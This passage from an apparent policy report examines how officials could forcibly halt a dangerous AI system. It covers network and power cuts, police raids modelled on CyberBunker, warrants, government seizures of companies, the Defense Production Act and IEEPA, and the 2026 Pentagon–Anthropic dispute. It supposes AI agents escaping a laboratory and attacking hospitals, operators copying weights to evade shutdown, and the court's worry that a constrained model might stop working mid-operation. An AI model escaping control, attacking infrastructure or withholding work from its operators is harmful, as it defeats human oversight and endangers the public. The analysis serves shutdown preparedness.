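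A network cut is harder on the building's other customers than a power cut. Backup generators give them time to move their work when the power is cut, but a network cut takes them offline at once, while the operator's own computing continues inside. A hospital that kept its records in the building would lose access to them, so officials would need either a way to keep the hospital connected or a plan for reaching the records on site.

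Cutting the network also locks out remote administrators. This stops a defiant operator from copying the weights or deleting evidence remotely, but an employee willing to shut the model down could not do so from home. Officials should ask such employees to shut it down before the carriers cut the connection, unless asking would alert someone who might copy the weights first.

Cutting the network and the power together would make up for some of the weaknesses of each. In the earlier example, a site at full load kept computing for 48 hours on diesel. If the carriers had isolated it at the start, the model could not have served the public or attacked anyone through the network during those two days. At a site with its own gas turbines, a training run could still continue offline until someone entered the building and stopped the machines.

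## Police seizure of a data centre: the CyberBunker raid

On the evening of September 26, 2019, more than 600 German police officers raided CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach. They arrested seven people and shut down several hundred servers. The raid followed nearly five years of investigation and five months of planning. Officials trying to stop a dangerous AI system might have only hours. American agents could get a warrant in that time, but they would struggle to find enough people who know how to shut down a large AI site.

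### A host that promised to keep its customers online

Herman-Johan Xennt, a Dutch businessman, acquired the bunker from the German government in June 2013 through a foundation he chaired. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2023), the site covered 13 hectares and the bunker had five underground floors with more than 300 rooms. Xennt rented servers to customers who never had to give their names and mostly paid in bitcoin. His website offered to host anything except child pornography and terrorism, and to keep customers online "no matter what", even against governments. One customer was Wall Street Market, which became the world's second-largest online marketplace for drugs and similar goods.

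CyberBunker's staff ignored police requests for information or deliberately answered them late. When one request revealed that a customer was running a drug market, Xennt destroyed the hard disk of that customer's server. Another time, an employee falsely told investigators that a customer's data was already gone. A defiant AI company could likewise delete its logs if warned of a raid, which is a good reason to arrive unannounced.

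The managers' internet provider had leverage over them that the police lacked. In a few cases the managers had a customer's server switched off after repeated complaints, but the BGH found that they did so only because they feared the provider would block their addresses or disconnect the whole bunker.

### Five years of preparation and one evening of entry

The state police began investigating in 2014 after a local tip, according to *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur* (2019), an article on a website about German bunkers. CyberBunker had made itself hard to trace by registering most of its internet addresses to a Dutch shell company and suggesting on its website that its servers were in the Netherlands. Police later told documentary makers that they had placed an undercover gardener and cleaner on the site.

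Police caught the suspects outside the bunker, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). An informant had arranged a business meal at which police arrested the founders, reports *NDR bespricht*, dokumentarfilm.info's note on a German television documentary. The arrests kept the people with the most authority over the servers away from the equipment during the raid.

The officers, who included the federal police's tactical unit, GSG 9, had to get past a fence, surveillance cameras and iron doors. The regional police chief, Johannes Kunz, said they had also "cracked the digital protections of the data center", according to DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019). Early reports counted 200 servers. *Amt, aber anders*, a brochure by the state criminal police (LKA Rheinland-Pfalz), later put the number at several hundred, holding two million gigabytes of data. Technicians spent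 three months at the site copying the data.

| Step | Time at CyberBunker | In an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the operator and its servers | Nearly five years | Hours for a known developer; possibly days if the source of an attack is unknown |
| Planning the entry | Five months | Hours, unless officials have a plan ready |
| Getting the managers out of the building | Arranged beforehand | Mostly a matter of luck |
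| Entering and taking control | One evening | Hours, or longer at a large site |
| Copying the data | Three months | Can wait until the system has stopped |

An emergency would leave no time to place undercover officers or win a manager's trust. Officials could do much of the other work before any dispute arose by collecting floor plans, electrical diagrams and the names of engineers for each large AI site. Floor plans would have mattered in the Traben-Trarbach bunker. The town's mayor, who had once worked there as a programmer, told DW that only the colours on the walls distinguished one floor from another (*Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground*, 2020). Visitors often couldn't tell whether they were at ground level or deep underground.

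### What the courts decided afterwards

Eight people went on trial in Trier in October 2020. Prosecutors accused them of assisting about 249,000 illegal transactions, according to DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021). In December 2021 the court convicted all eight of membership in a criminal organisation but acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes. Xennt received five years and nine months in prison. Six others received sentences ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the eighth received a one-year suspended sentence.

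The acquittals came about because the Trier court could not show that the defendants knew what was on the relevant servers when they provided their services. For some charges, it could not link a defendant to a particular server at all. German law requires a helper to have intent covering both their own assistance and the crime being assisted, which Safferling (2023) calls double intent in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*. The BGH upheld the convictions and acquittals in September 2023.

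*Darknet operators of "cyber bunker" convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021) reports that prosecutors opened 227 further cases against customers but had to drop most of them because they could not identify the people involved. Four years after the raid, the BGH told the lower court to reconsider whether the state could keep the seized equipment.

The servers went off on the first night, so the later failure of the most serious charges did not affect the shutdown. In an AI case, prosecutors who wanted to convict a cloud company's managers for hosting a dangerous model would again face the question of what the managers knew. Delivering the halt order to those managers by name, with a description of the harm, would make it much harder for them to claim they did not know.

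### Getting an American warrant by telephone

US federal agents can get a search warrant remotely. Rules 4.1 and 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure let a magistrate judge take sworn evidence by telephone or electronically and send back a signed warrant. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a Supreme Court case about drunk driving, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in one Kansas county had returned emailed warrants in less than 15 minutes. An AI case would need a longer statement than a drunk-driving case, since the judge would want to know what the system was doing and which machines ran it. To enter between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., agents would also have to show good cause.

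The warrant must concern a crime. It can authorise agents to take evidence of the crime or property used to commit it, even if the owner is not a suspect. Whether a warrant is available to enforce a halt order therefore depends on the law behind the order. Wilfully breaking the export order of June 2026 would have been a crime, so a judge could have issued a warrant if Anthropic had knowingly kept serving foreigners, provided the judge accepted that using a model is an export. The AI Kill Switch Act creates no offence, so refusing an order under it would not by itself justify a search.

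Hacking laws might fill the gap if the system was attacking other computers. But they generally punish people who act knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose agents had escaped might not have intended the attack. Prosecutors would have a better argument if the developer had been told about the attack and had left the agents running.

A magistrate judge can usually authorise searches only within one federal district, so prosecutors might need warrants from three judges if a model is running in Texas, Ohio and New Mexico. They could send all three judges nearly the same statement.

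In the hypothetical case at the start, the operator refused six hours after the decision to halt the model. Suppose prosecutors then took two hours to get a warrant, and agents were already waiting at the gate when it was issued. If the shutdown itself took half an hour, the model would stop 8.5 hours after the decision, plus the time needed to secure the building. The same case took 78.5 hours when officials waited for a court order to make the operator comply.

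### Entering without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects homes and businesses from unreasonable searches, but it allows officers to enter without a warrant in some emergencies. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building and may stay for a reasonable time to investigate the cause. Officers may also enter to protect someone from imminent serious injury or to stop the destruction of evidence.

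If an AI system were shutting down hospitals from a known building, agents would have a strong case for going in without a warrant and stopping the machines. Fear that a training run might produce a dangerous model next month would not be enough. Officers who don't try to get a warrant also weaken their case, because warrants are easy to get by telephone and a judge will ask afterwards whether they had time to call.

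The emergency exception to the warrant requirement lasts only as long as the emergency. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978) the US Supreme Court ruled that a four-day warrantless search of a flat after a shooting was unconstitutional, because officers had already dealt with the danger. Agents at an AI site could probably switch off the servers without a warrant, but would then need one to read the disks.

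Officers who cannot yet search a place can secure it while a colleague seeks a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Court approved of police keeping a man from entering his home unaccompanied for about two hours because they reasonably feared he would destroy drugs inside. Agents could use the same reasoning to keep a developer's staff away from their computers. Administrators could still log in from home, so agents would also need the carriers to cut the site's network links at the same moment.

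### Who could go in

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has the best mix of armed officers and technical staff for the job. Each of its 56 field offices has a tactical team, and the bureau says its Hostage Rescue Team can deploy within four hours. Its Cyber Action Team investigates computer intrusions and can travel at short notice. State and local police would usually arrive first, and could close the roads and guard the gates. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would handle orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, has technical staff but no comparable force of armed officers.

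Soldiers face tighter limits. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. A separate law bars military personnel from directly taking part in searches, seizures and arrests without specific authority. The military may still lend police equipment and give expert advice, so a Cyber Command specialist could tell FBI agents which machines to isolate. The 1878 Act does not cover the National Guard when a governor commands it, although state law still limits what the Guard can do.

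The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the President use troops when unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the ordinary courts. The President must first publicly order those responsible to disperse. In September 1957, Dwight Eisenhower issued such an order after a mob kept black students out of a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, in defiance of a federal court. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division arrived the next day.

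Little Rock is evidence that troops can move fast enough, but the law on deploying them is a poor fit for an AI company's refusal. If the FBI can enter with a warrant, the courts are still working. The case for troops would be stronger if armed guards drove the agents away or a governor sent state forces to protect the site. Otherwise, soldiers would add legal risk without supplying the engineers the police are most likely to lack.

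### A bunker and an AI campus

CyberBunker was fortified but small. The government's sales advertisement, quoted in *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur*, gave its floor area as 5,526 square metres. By comparison, in March 2025 Crusoe announced a plan for the campus it was building for OpenAI's models in Abilene, Texas, to have eight buildings with four million square feet (about 370,000 square metres) of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts of power.

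| | CyberBunker | Abilene campus, as planned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main buildings | One bunker | Eight |
| Floor area | 5,526 m² | About 370,000 m² |
| Computing equipment | Several hundred servers | Up to about 400,000 AI chips |
| Electricity | Perhaps 200 kilowatts | 1.2 gigawatts |

The bunker's electricity figure is a rough estimate that assumes 400 servers using 500 watts each. Police wouldn't need to fill every hall of the campus. A few hundred officers could hold the gates, the control rooms and the electrical equipment while engineers did the rest of the shutdown. The campus has about 67 times the bunker's floor area, so matching the raid's number of officers per square metre would take some 40,000 people, roughly three times as many as the FBI has special agents.

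The number of sites is a bigger obstacle. In September 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans for five more American sites, which would bring the total to six. If a model ran at all six, agents would have to enter them at the same time, because otherwise staff at the last site could copy the weights elsewhere while agents were still at the first. The FBI has enough field offices to coordinate this, but it would need six sets of warrants, plans and engineers on the same night. CyberBunker was far easier to stop because its operators had moved all their servers to one address.

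An AI campus is easier to seize than the bunker in some respects. Construction firms, fire services and the electricity company all know something about its layout. Most of its employees took ordinary jobs and have no wish to fight the police.

### Engineers who know the plant

Officers who pull the wrong switch may hurt themselves without stopping the model. A large site has high-voltage equipment and pressurised cooling pipes. When grid power is cut, its batteries stay live and its generators start automatically. Some fire-suppression systems displace oxygen, so setting one off in an occupied room can be dangerous.

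Many data halls have an emergency power-off control for fires, which disconnects the computers from both the grid and the batteries. This is probably the fastest way for an outsider to stop a hall's servers. Not every hall has one, because operators dislike the risk of an expensive accident, so agents should check before they arrive.

Federal law lets agents bring civilians to help carry out a warrant as long as an officer is present. The government could recruit engineers from the contractor that built the site, or from the national laboratories, which run their own liquid-cooled supercomputers. It would be better to sign them up in advance, because a contractor may be reluctant to help raid a good customer at two hours' notice.

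Forcing the operator's staff to help would be slower. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that the order exceeded the court's powers. Six weeks later the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the dispute was resolved. Agents who need passwords from a company that refuses to cooperate could face a similar delay, but they could cut the power without a password.

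### Cutting the power or saving the evidence

Cutting the power stops a model at once but erases anything held only in the computers' working memory. That may include an AI agent's latest instructions, the programs it was running and the keys to encrypted disks. Without those keys, investigators may be unable to read much of the data on the servers. The model's weights normally survive on storage drives.

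If the system does harm over the network, agents can cut its connections first, save the memory of a few important machines and then switch off the power. This delays the shutdown by perhaps an hour, during which the system can do little outside the building. If agents suspect a connection that nobody has found, or if the system controls something dangerous on the site, they should cut the power immediately, even though the data in memory will be lost.

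Investigators could copy the weights and the most recent logs first and leave the other drives sealed until later. The German technicians copied two million gigabytes in about three months. At that rate, copying the two terabytes of weights in the earlier network example would take about two hours. Each copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft, so a sealed room at the site may be safer than a police evidence store.

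The evidence from the servers justified the effort of obtaining it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) named it as one of the main supports for the convictions, along with a manager's confession and CyberBunker's own website. After an AI emergency, engineers would need similar records to find out why the system acted as it did and whether copies elsewhere might do the same.

### Megaupload's stranded customers

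Few people complained about losing access to CyberBunker. A year after the raid, investigators told DW that they had not yet found any legal content on its servers. An AI campus may also run software for hospitals, banks and universities. The US government's shutdown of the file-storage service Megaupload on January 19, 2012, is therefore a better warning of how seizing a campus could affect customers.

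Prosecutors accused Megaupload of making its money from pirated films and music, but many people used it to store their own files. The FBI searched the premises of Carpathia, the Virginia company that rented servers to Megaupload, and copied selected data. The service went offline, but the servers stayed where they were. Eight days later prosecutors wrote that they had finished their search and that the hosting companies might begin deleting files on February 2.

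Carpathia was left with 1,103 servers holding 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of data. It told the court that keeping them cost $9,000 a day, and Megaupload could not pay because the government had frozen its assets. Kyle Goodwin, an Ohio man who filmed high-school sports, was one of the customers who lost access to their files. His own hard drive had failed shortly before the raid, so he asked the court for his videos. The government opposed his request, arguing that it did not have the files, and his lawyers were still litigating more than five years later. In the Netherlands, another host, LeaseWeb, wiped 630 of Megaupload's servers in 2013.

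Leaving the equipment in place is the only practical choice at an AI campus. If the chips at Abilene sit in racks of 72, there are more than 5,000 racks, each weighing over a tonne. But if a government seals a building without taking charge of it, the landlord can be left with the bill and customers can have no one to ask for their data. Prosecutors could avoid this by asking the judge to appoint a custodian, decide who pays, and set a date by which uninvolved customers can collect their data. They could ask for this in the application to seal the building or the next morning.

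## Government takeover of a defiant company: Montgomery Ward and the steel mills

A raid gives police control of an AI company's machines. If the government took over the whole company, officials would also control its staff, passwords and cloud contracts, and could order the shutdown themselves. American presidents have taken over companies quickly. In April 1944 Franklin Roosevelt seized the Chicago operations of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, and two days later soldiers carried its chairman out of his office. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in a single evening, but the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no power to seize them. Both presidents wanted to keep businesses running. No law in force today clearly allows a president to take over an AI company to switch off its model.

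### Roosevelt seizes Montgomery Ward

By 1943 Montgomery Ward had 600 stores, 78,000 employees and 30 million customers. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. In 1942 he accepted a union contract at the Chicago warehouse only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to, and a year later he refused to renew it. He also defied the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled wartime labour disputes. The union went on strike on April 12, 1944.

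Roosevelt signed the seizure order on April 25. He relied partly on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which let the president take "immediate possession" of any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce things useful to the war. Avery's lawyers argued that the company's main business had nothing to do with the war (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). Attorney General Francis Biddle replied that one of the company's divisions made aircraft parts, and that the company had called itself essential to the war when it wanted scarce materials. Biddle also claimed that the Constitution itself let a wartime president prevent labour disputes that threatened the war effort.

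An official from the Commerce Department went to Avery's office early on April 26. A US marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers joined the official later. The next morning Avery sat down in his office and refused to leave, so Biddle told the soldiers to carry him out. Newspapers across the country ran a front-page photograph of the soldiers carrying him.

Avery lost his office but could still run most of the company by telephone. The government returned the company less than two weeks later. By then a Gallup poll had found that about 60 per cent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake.

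An AI company's executive could keep control in the same way through remote access. Officials taking over the company would have to cancel the old managers' passwords before removing anyone from the building, and tell the cloud companies to take instructions only from the government.

### The second seizure and an unfinished court case

Avery did not change his mind, and in December workers at Montgomery Ward's Detroit stores went on strike. The government seized the company's operations in nine cities on December 27, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences*. This time Roosevelt put Secretary of War Henry Stimson in charge of the properties, though Stimson had objected in April that soldiers should not have to work as shop clerks.

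The government also asked a federal court to confirm that the seizure was legal. In January 1945 the judge ruled that neither the statute nor the Constitution allowed it. In June an appeals court reversed him, reading "production" to include handling and transporting goods, with one judge dissenting. The government returned the properties on October 18, and in November the Supreme Court set the appeals ruling aside because there was nothing left to decide.

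The Army had held the properties for nearly ten months, including more than four months after losing in the district court. A takeover whose legality is in doubt can therefore last long enough to stop a dangerous model. But the government had at least a plausible basis in statute here, and the judges disagreed mainly about what one word in the statute covered.

### Truman seizes the steel mills

Truman had no such statute in 1952. The War Labor Disputes Act had expired, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 instead let him ask a court to suspend a national strike for up to 80 days while a committee investigated. Congress had considered adding a power to seize companies and rejected it.

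The steelworkers planned to strike at 12:01 a.m. on April 9, during the Korean War. Truman announced the seizure on radio and television at 10:30 the night before, and it took effect at midnight. Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. They obeyed under protest, and the union called off the strike. Sawyer needed no soldiers because almost everyone kept doing the same job.

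The companies went to court at once. A judge refused them a restraining order on April 9, but on April 29 another judge, David Pine, ruled that the seizure was illegal. Steelworkers walked out in response for several days. Pine issued an injunction on April 30, and an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court then let the government keep the mills until the Court decided the case, but forbade Sawyer to change wages or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed.

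On June 2, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no legal power to seize the mills. Waxman and Weitzman point out that the government had copied much of its constitutional argument from its Montgomery Ward briefs. The companies got their mills back, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

| | Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | Steel mills, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
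| Time from order to formal control | About a day | About 90 minutes |
| Who ran the business | Officials, with Avery still managing by telephone | The companies' own presidents |
| Legal basis | A wartime statute and the president's own powers | The president's own powers alone |
| How long it lasted | Less than two weeks | 55 days |
| How it ended | The government gave the company back | The Supreme Court ruled against the president |

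Both presidents quickly gained control on paper, but how much they could do with it depended on the people who ran the businesses. The same would be true of an AI company. In the hypothetical case at the start, if a statute allowed a takeover and the company's engineers immediately accepted their new managers, the model would stop after 6.5 hours, just as if the operator had obeyed. If the engineers sided with their old managers, officials would have to raid the data centre or persuade the cloud companies to stop the machines.

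Shutting down AI systems would be easier than keeping a steel industry running, because the government would need only a few cooperative people. It would also be easier to finish before a court could intervene. Truman kept the mills for 55 days without legal right to them. But the judge who heard the companies on April 9 could have ended the seizure that day, and officials can't count on a lenient judge.

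### Robert Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority in the steel case but wrote a separate opinion, which courts still use to judge claims of presidential power. He thought the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the legality of the action may depend more on events than on legal theory. Power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. The action is then lawful only if the Constitution gives that power to the president alone.

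Jackson placed the steel seizure at the "lowest ebb" of presidential power because Congress had chosen other ways of dealing with strikes. If a president seized an AI company today without a statute, government lawyers would try to place the seizure in the "zone of twilight". They could argue that Congress has never decided who may take control of an AI company in an emergency. An ongoing attack on hospitals or power stations would greatly strengthen their case.

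The company would answer that Congress has addressed emergency control of industry many times and has kept the power to seize companies narrow. In 1952 the Defense Production Act still let the president requisition property under certain conditions, but that power lapsed in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill a compulsory military order. The government may then run the plant only to produce what it needs, so the law is a poor basis for shutting one down.

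The AI Kill Switch Act could weaken the case for a takeover, because it would create a procedure for stopping a model but no power to seize the company. A court might then conclude, as in the steel case, that Congress had chosen its remedy and left seizure out. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence to the bill stating that it does not limit any other emergency power.

The government could owe the company compensation even if the takeover were lawful. In 1951 the Supreme Court ordered the government to compensate the Pewee Coal Company for losses from its wartime seizure. The sum was only about $2,200, but an AI company that earns more than $100 million a day could claim billions after a month. The government would reply that it owes nothing for stopping a dangerous activity. That argument would be strongest if the government only switched off the model, and weaker if it also used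 the company's chips or staff for its own work.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before anyone else's and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. A person who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A company given such an order would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge for a restraining order, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

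Officials would have to use these powers in an unfamiliar way to halt a model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the government could reserve scarce chips for developers that met its licensing conditions, or order the others to prioritize work that did not involve potentially dangerous models. Officials might also place a priority order for the chips running a particular model. A cloud company would then have to take the chips from the developer, and the Act would protect the company from being sued for damages.

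The Act is worded broadly enough to make these ideas plausible. Its definition of national defence now covers many kinds of emergency, and under government guidance, officials can use the Act against cyberattacks and terrorism. The institute also doubts the common objection that the law concerns production, not restriction. Critics raised this objection in 2023, when President Joe Biden used a different part of the Act to make developers report on their models.

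No administration has used the Defense Production Act's allocation power since the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the Act to get more masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone making something. Courts are also sceptical when the government claims a vast new power from vague wording, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. A court might uphold an order that took chips for real government work, but an order to leave the same chips idle would be much harder to defend.

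The Act's time limits are another weakness. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, but the extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September of that year, so any later order would depend on another renewal.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the Act among the more promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI. The Act would suit an order against a Chinese developer's model, or against foreign customers of an American one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large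 models.

An American company running its own model at home is a much harder target. Officials could argue that foreign shareholders or customers have an interest in its property, but they would still need a foreign threat, and an agent that escaped from a California laboratory would not be one. They would have a better argument if a foreign government had stolen the model or was directing its attacks. Even then, the president could freeze property but not take ownership of it. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

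The Act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In September 2020 a federal judge relied on those exemptions to block a ban on new downloads of TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, hours before it was due to start. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are informational materials, but this would be a weak argument if the model was breaking into computers. In early 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not authorise President Donald Trump's emergency tariffs, so officials who wanted to use it against a domestic company would face a sceptical court.

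### The Pentagon demands fewer restrictions on Claude

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic let the military use its Claude models more widely. The case is about compelling a service rather than halting one, but it is still useful evidence of how far a government will go when an AI company refuses, and of how the courts respond.

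The Pentagon had told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the government or the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

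Rozenshtein thought the strength of that threat depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If he wanted the same model without the contract terms, the broad power to allocate services somewhat favoured the government. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, he would in effect be ordering a new product, and the Act does not clearly allow that. Forced retraining might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

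The Pentagon's main argument was about who should make military decisions. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) sympathetically summarises it as the view that Congress, the courts and the chain of command hold the military accountable, and that a supplier's contract should not do so. Officials also worried about losing an important tool mid-operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made the Pentagon wonder whether the company might cut off access.

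Anthropic refused the demand on February 26. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal included the same two principles, although OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards and its own staff than on contractual bans.

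That same Friday, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the agency that manages government purchasing suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove them. A customer can stop using a model within hours if it has a replacement or can do without it, but the military could not stop that quickly. If officials want to halt a model that the military relies on, the Pentagon itself may ask for a delay.

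### Two courts reach different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had used two statutes with different rules on judicial review.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures temporarily | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
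| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, two to one |
| Main reason | The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | The law covers a supplier's restrictions even if its motives are good |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic. She thought the government's actions contradicted its claim of a security threat. Days before he called the company dangerous, Hegseth had suggested using a law for essential suppliers. The day after the formal designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal. But Lin rejected a separate claim based on the steel case, because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. A president has far more freedom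 to choose the government's suppliers than to seize a private company.

Lin also found that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that copy. A halt order to the developer would therefore not stop that copy. Officials would have to send another order to the Pentagon, or to the contractor or cloud company running the model.

The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but said the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. They also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted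 in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law targeted sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

The dissent is more convincing on whether Anthropic might sabotage the Pentagon, since nothing in Lin's account suggests that the company hid its restrictions. The majority has a stronger argument about dependence, because a military that needs regular updates from one supplier has reason to worry about that supplier's terms, whatever the supplier's motives. But the Pentagon could have addressed most of that worry by ending the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help it do.

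*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its position in early September, although the administration was divided. After the September ruling, the designation under the 2018 law remained in force while Lin's injunction covered the other measures. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

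If the ruling stands, officials could threaten a company that refused a halt order with the loss of its military business. The threat would be serious, since Anthropic estimated that the measures Lin blocked could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. But Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand knowing that such a penalty might follow, whereas in June it obeyed a binding export order within five hours. Even after losing its military contracts, a company can keep its model running for everyone else.

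## Closing a business the same day: failed banks and unsafe mines

Truman took over the steel mills in an evening but lost them in court because no statute authorized the seizure. Other American officials close businesses just as fast under laws written for the purpose. On March 10, 2023, California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had $209 billion in assets, the morning after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of a mine immediately. In both industries, lawmakers decided years beforehand who may order a closure, what justifies one and when the owner can go to court, but no government has settled all of this for AI.

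### How California closed Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Its parent company planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, normally covers only $250,000 per customer. Most of the money at SVB was above that limit, and customers rushed to withdraw it.

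DFPI (2023), California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, says the withdrawal requests on March 9 came within eight hours, or nearly $1.5 million a second. Its commissioner, Hewlett (2023), told the Senate they came within 24 hours. In both accounts, customers asked for about a quarter of the bank's deposits.

| Time in March 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9, close of business | SVB's cash balance is about minus $958 million |
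| Thursday night | Federal Reserve staff help the bank look for assets to borrow against |
| Friday 10, by 8:56 a.m. in California | The state closes SVB and appoints the FDIC as receiver |
| Friday 10, at closing | The FDIC moves insured deposits to a new bank |
| Sunday 12 | The federal government decides to protect all deposits |
| Monday 13, morning | Customers regain access to all their money |

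DFPI closed the bank with a two-page document, *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023). Hewlett found that the bank was short of cash, insolvent and operating unsafely, and treated each finding as enough on its own to justify the closure. She needed no judge's approval. The Block's *Silicon Valley Bank closed by California regulator* (2023) reported the closure at 11:56 a.m. Eastern time, before most Californian offices had opened.

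National Mortgage News reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had the equivalent of 20 full-time staff supervising the bank before it failed. They didn't prevent the failure, but on Thursday night regulators already knew who ran the bank and where it kept its records.

One official closed the bank with a signature. The FDIC (2023) told the Senate that rescuing its large depositors required recommendations from the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and approval from the Treasury Secretary after consulting the President. A similar division would be sensible for AI. A fairly junior official could stop a system for a short time, and ministers could decide the more consequential questions over the following days.

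### Why the owners could not block the closure

Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a receiver immediately takes over the rights and powers of the bank and of its shareholders, directors and officers, so SVB's directors could no longer instruct its staff or move its money. The FDIC removed the senior managers, according to S&P Global, but offered other employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their usual pay. On March 14, the FDIC reminded suppliers that they had to keep performing contracts that had passed to the new bank.

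The Act also forbids courts to "restrain or affect" the receiver's use of its powers. Judges make a narrow exception when a receiver does something the law doesn't allow at all. Owners can challenge the receiver's appointment only after it has happened. The owners of a nationally chartered bank have 30 days to ask a court to remove the receiver, while challenges to the closure of a state bank like SVB begin under state law.

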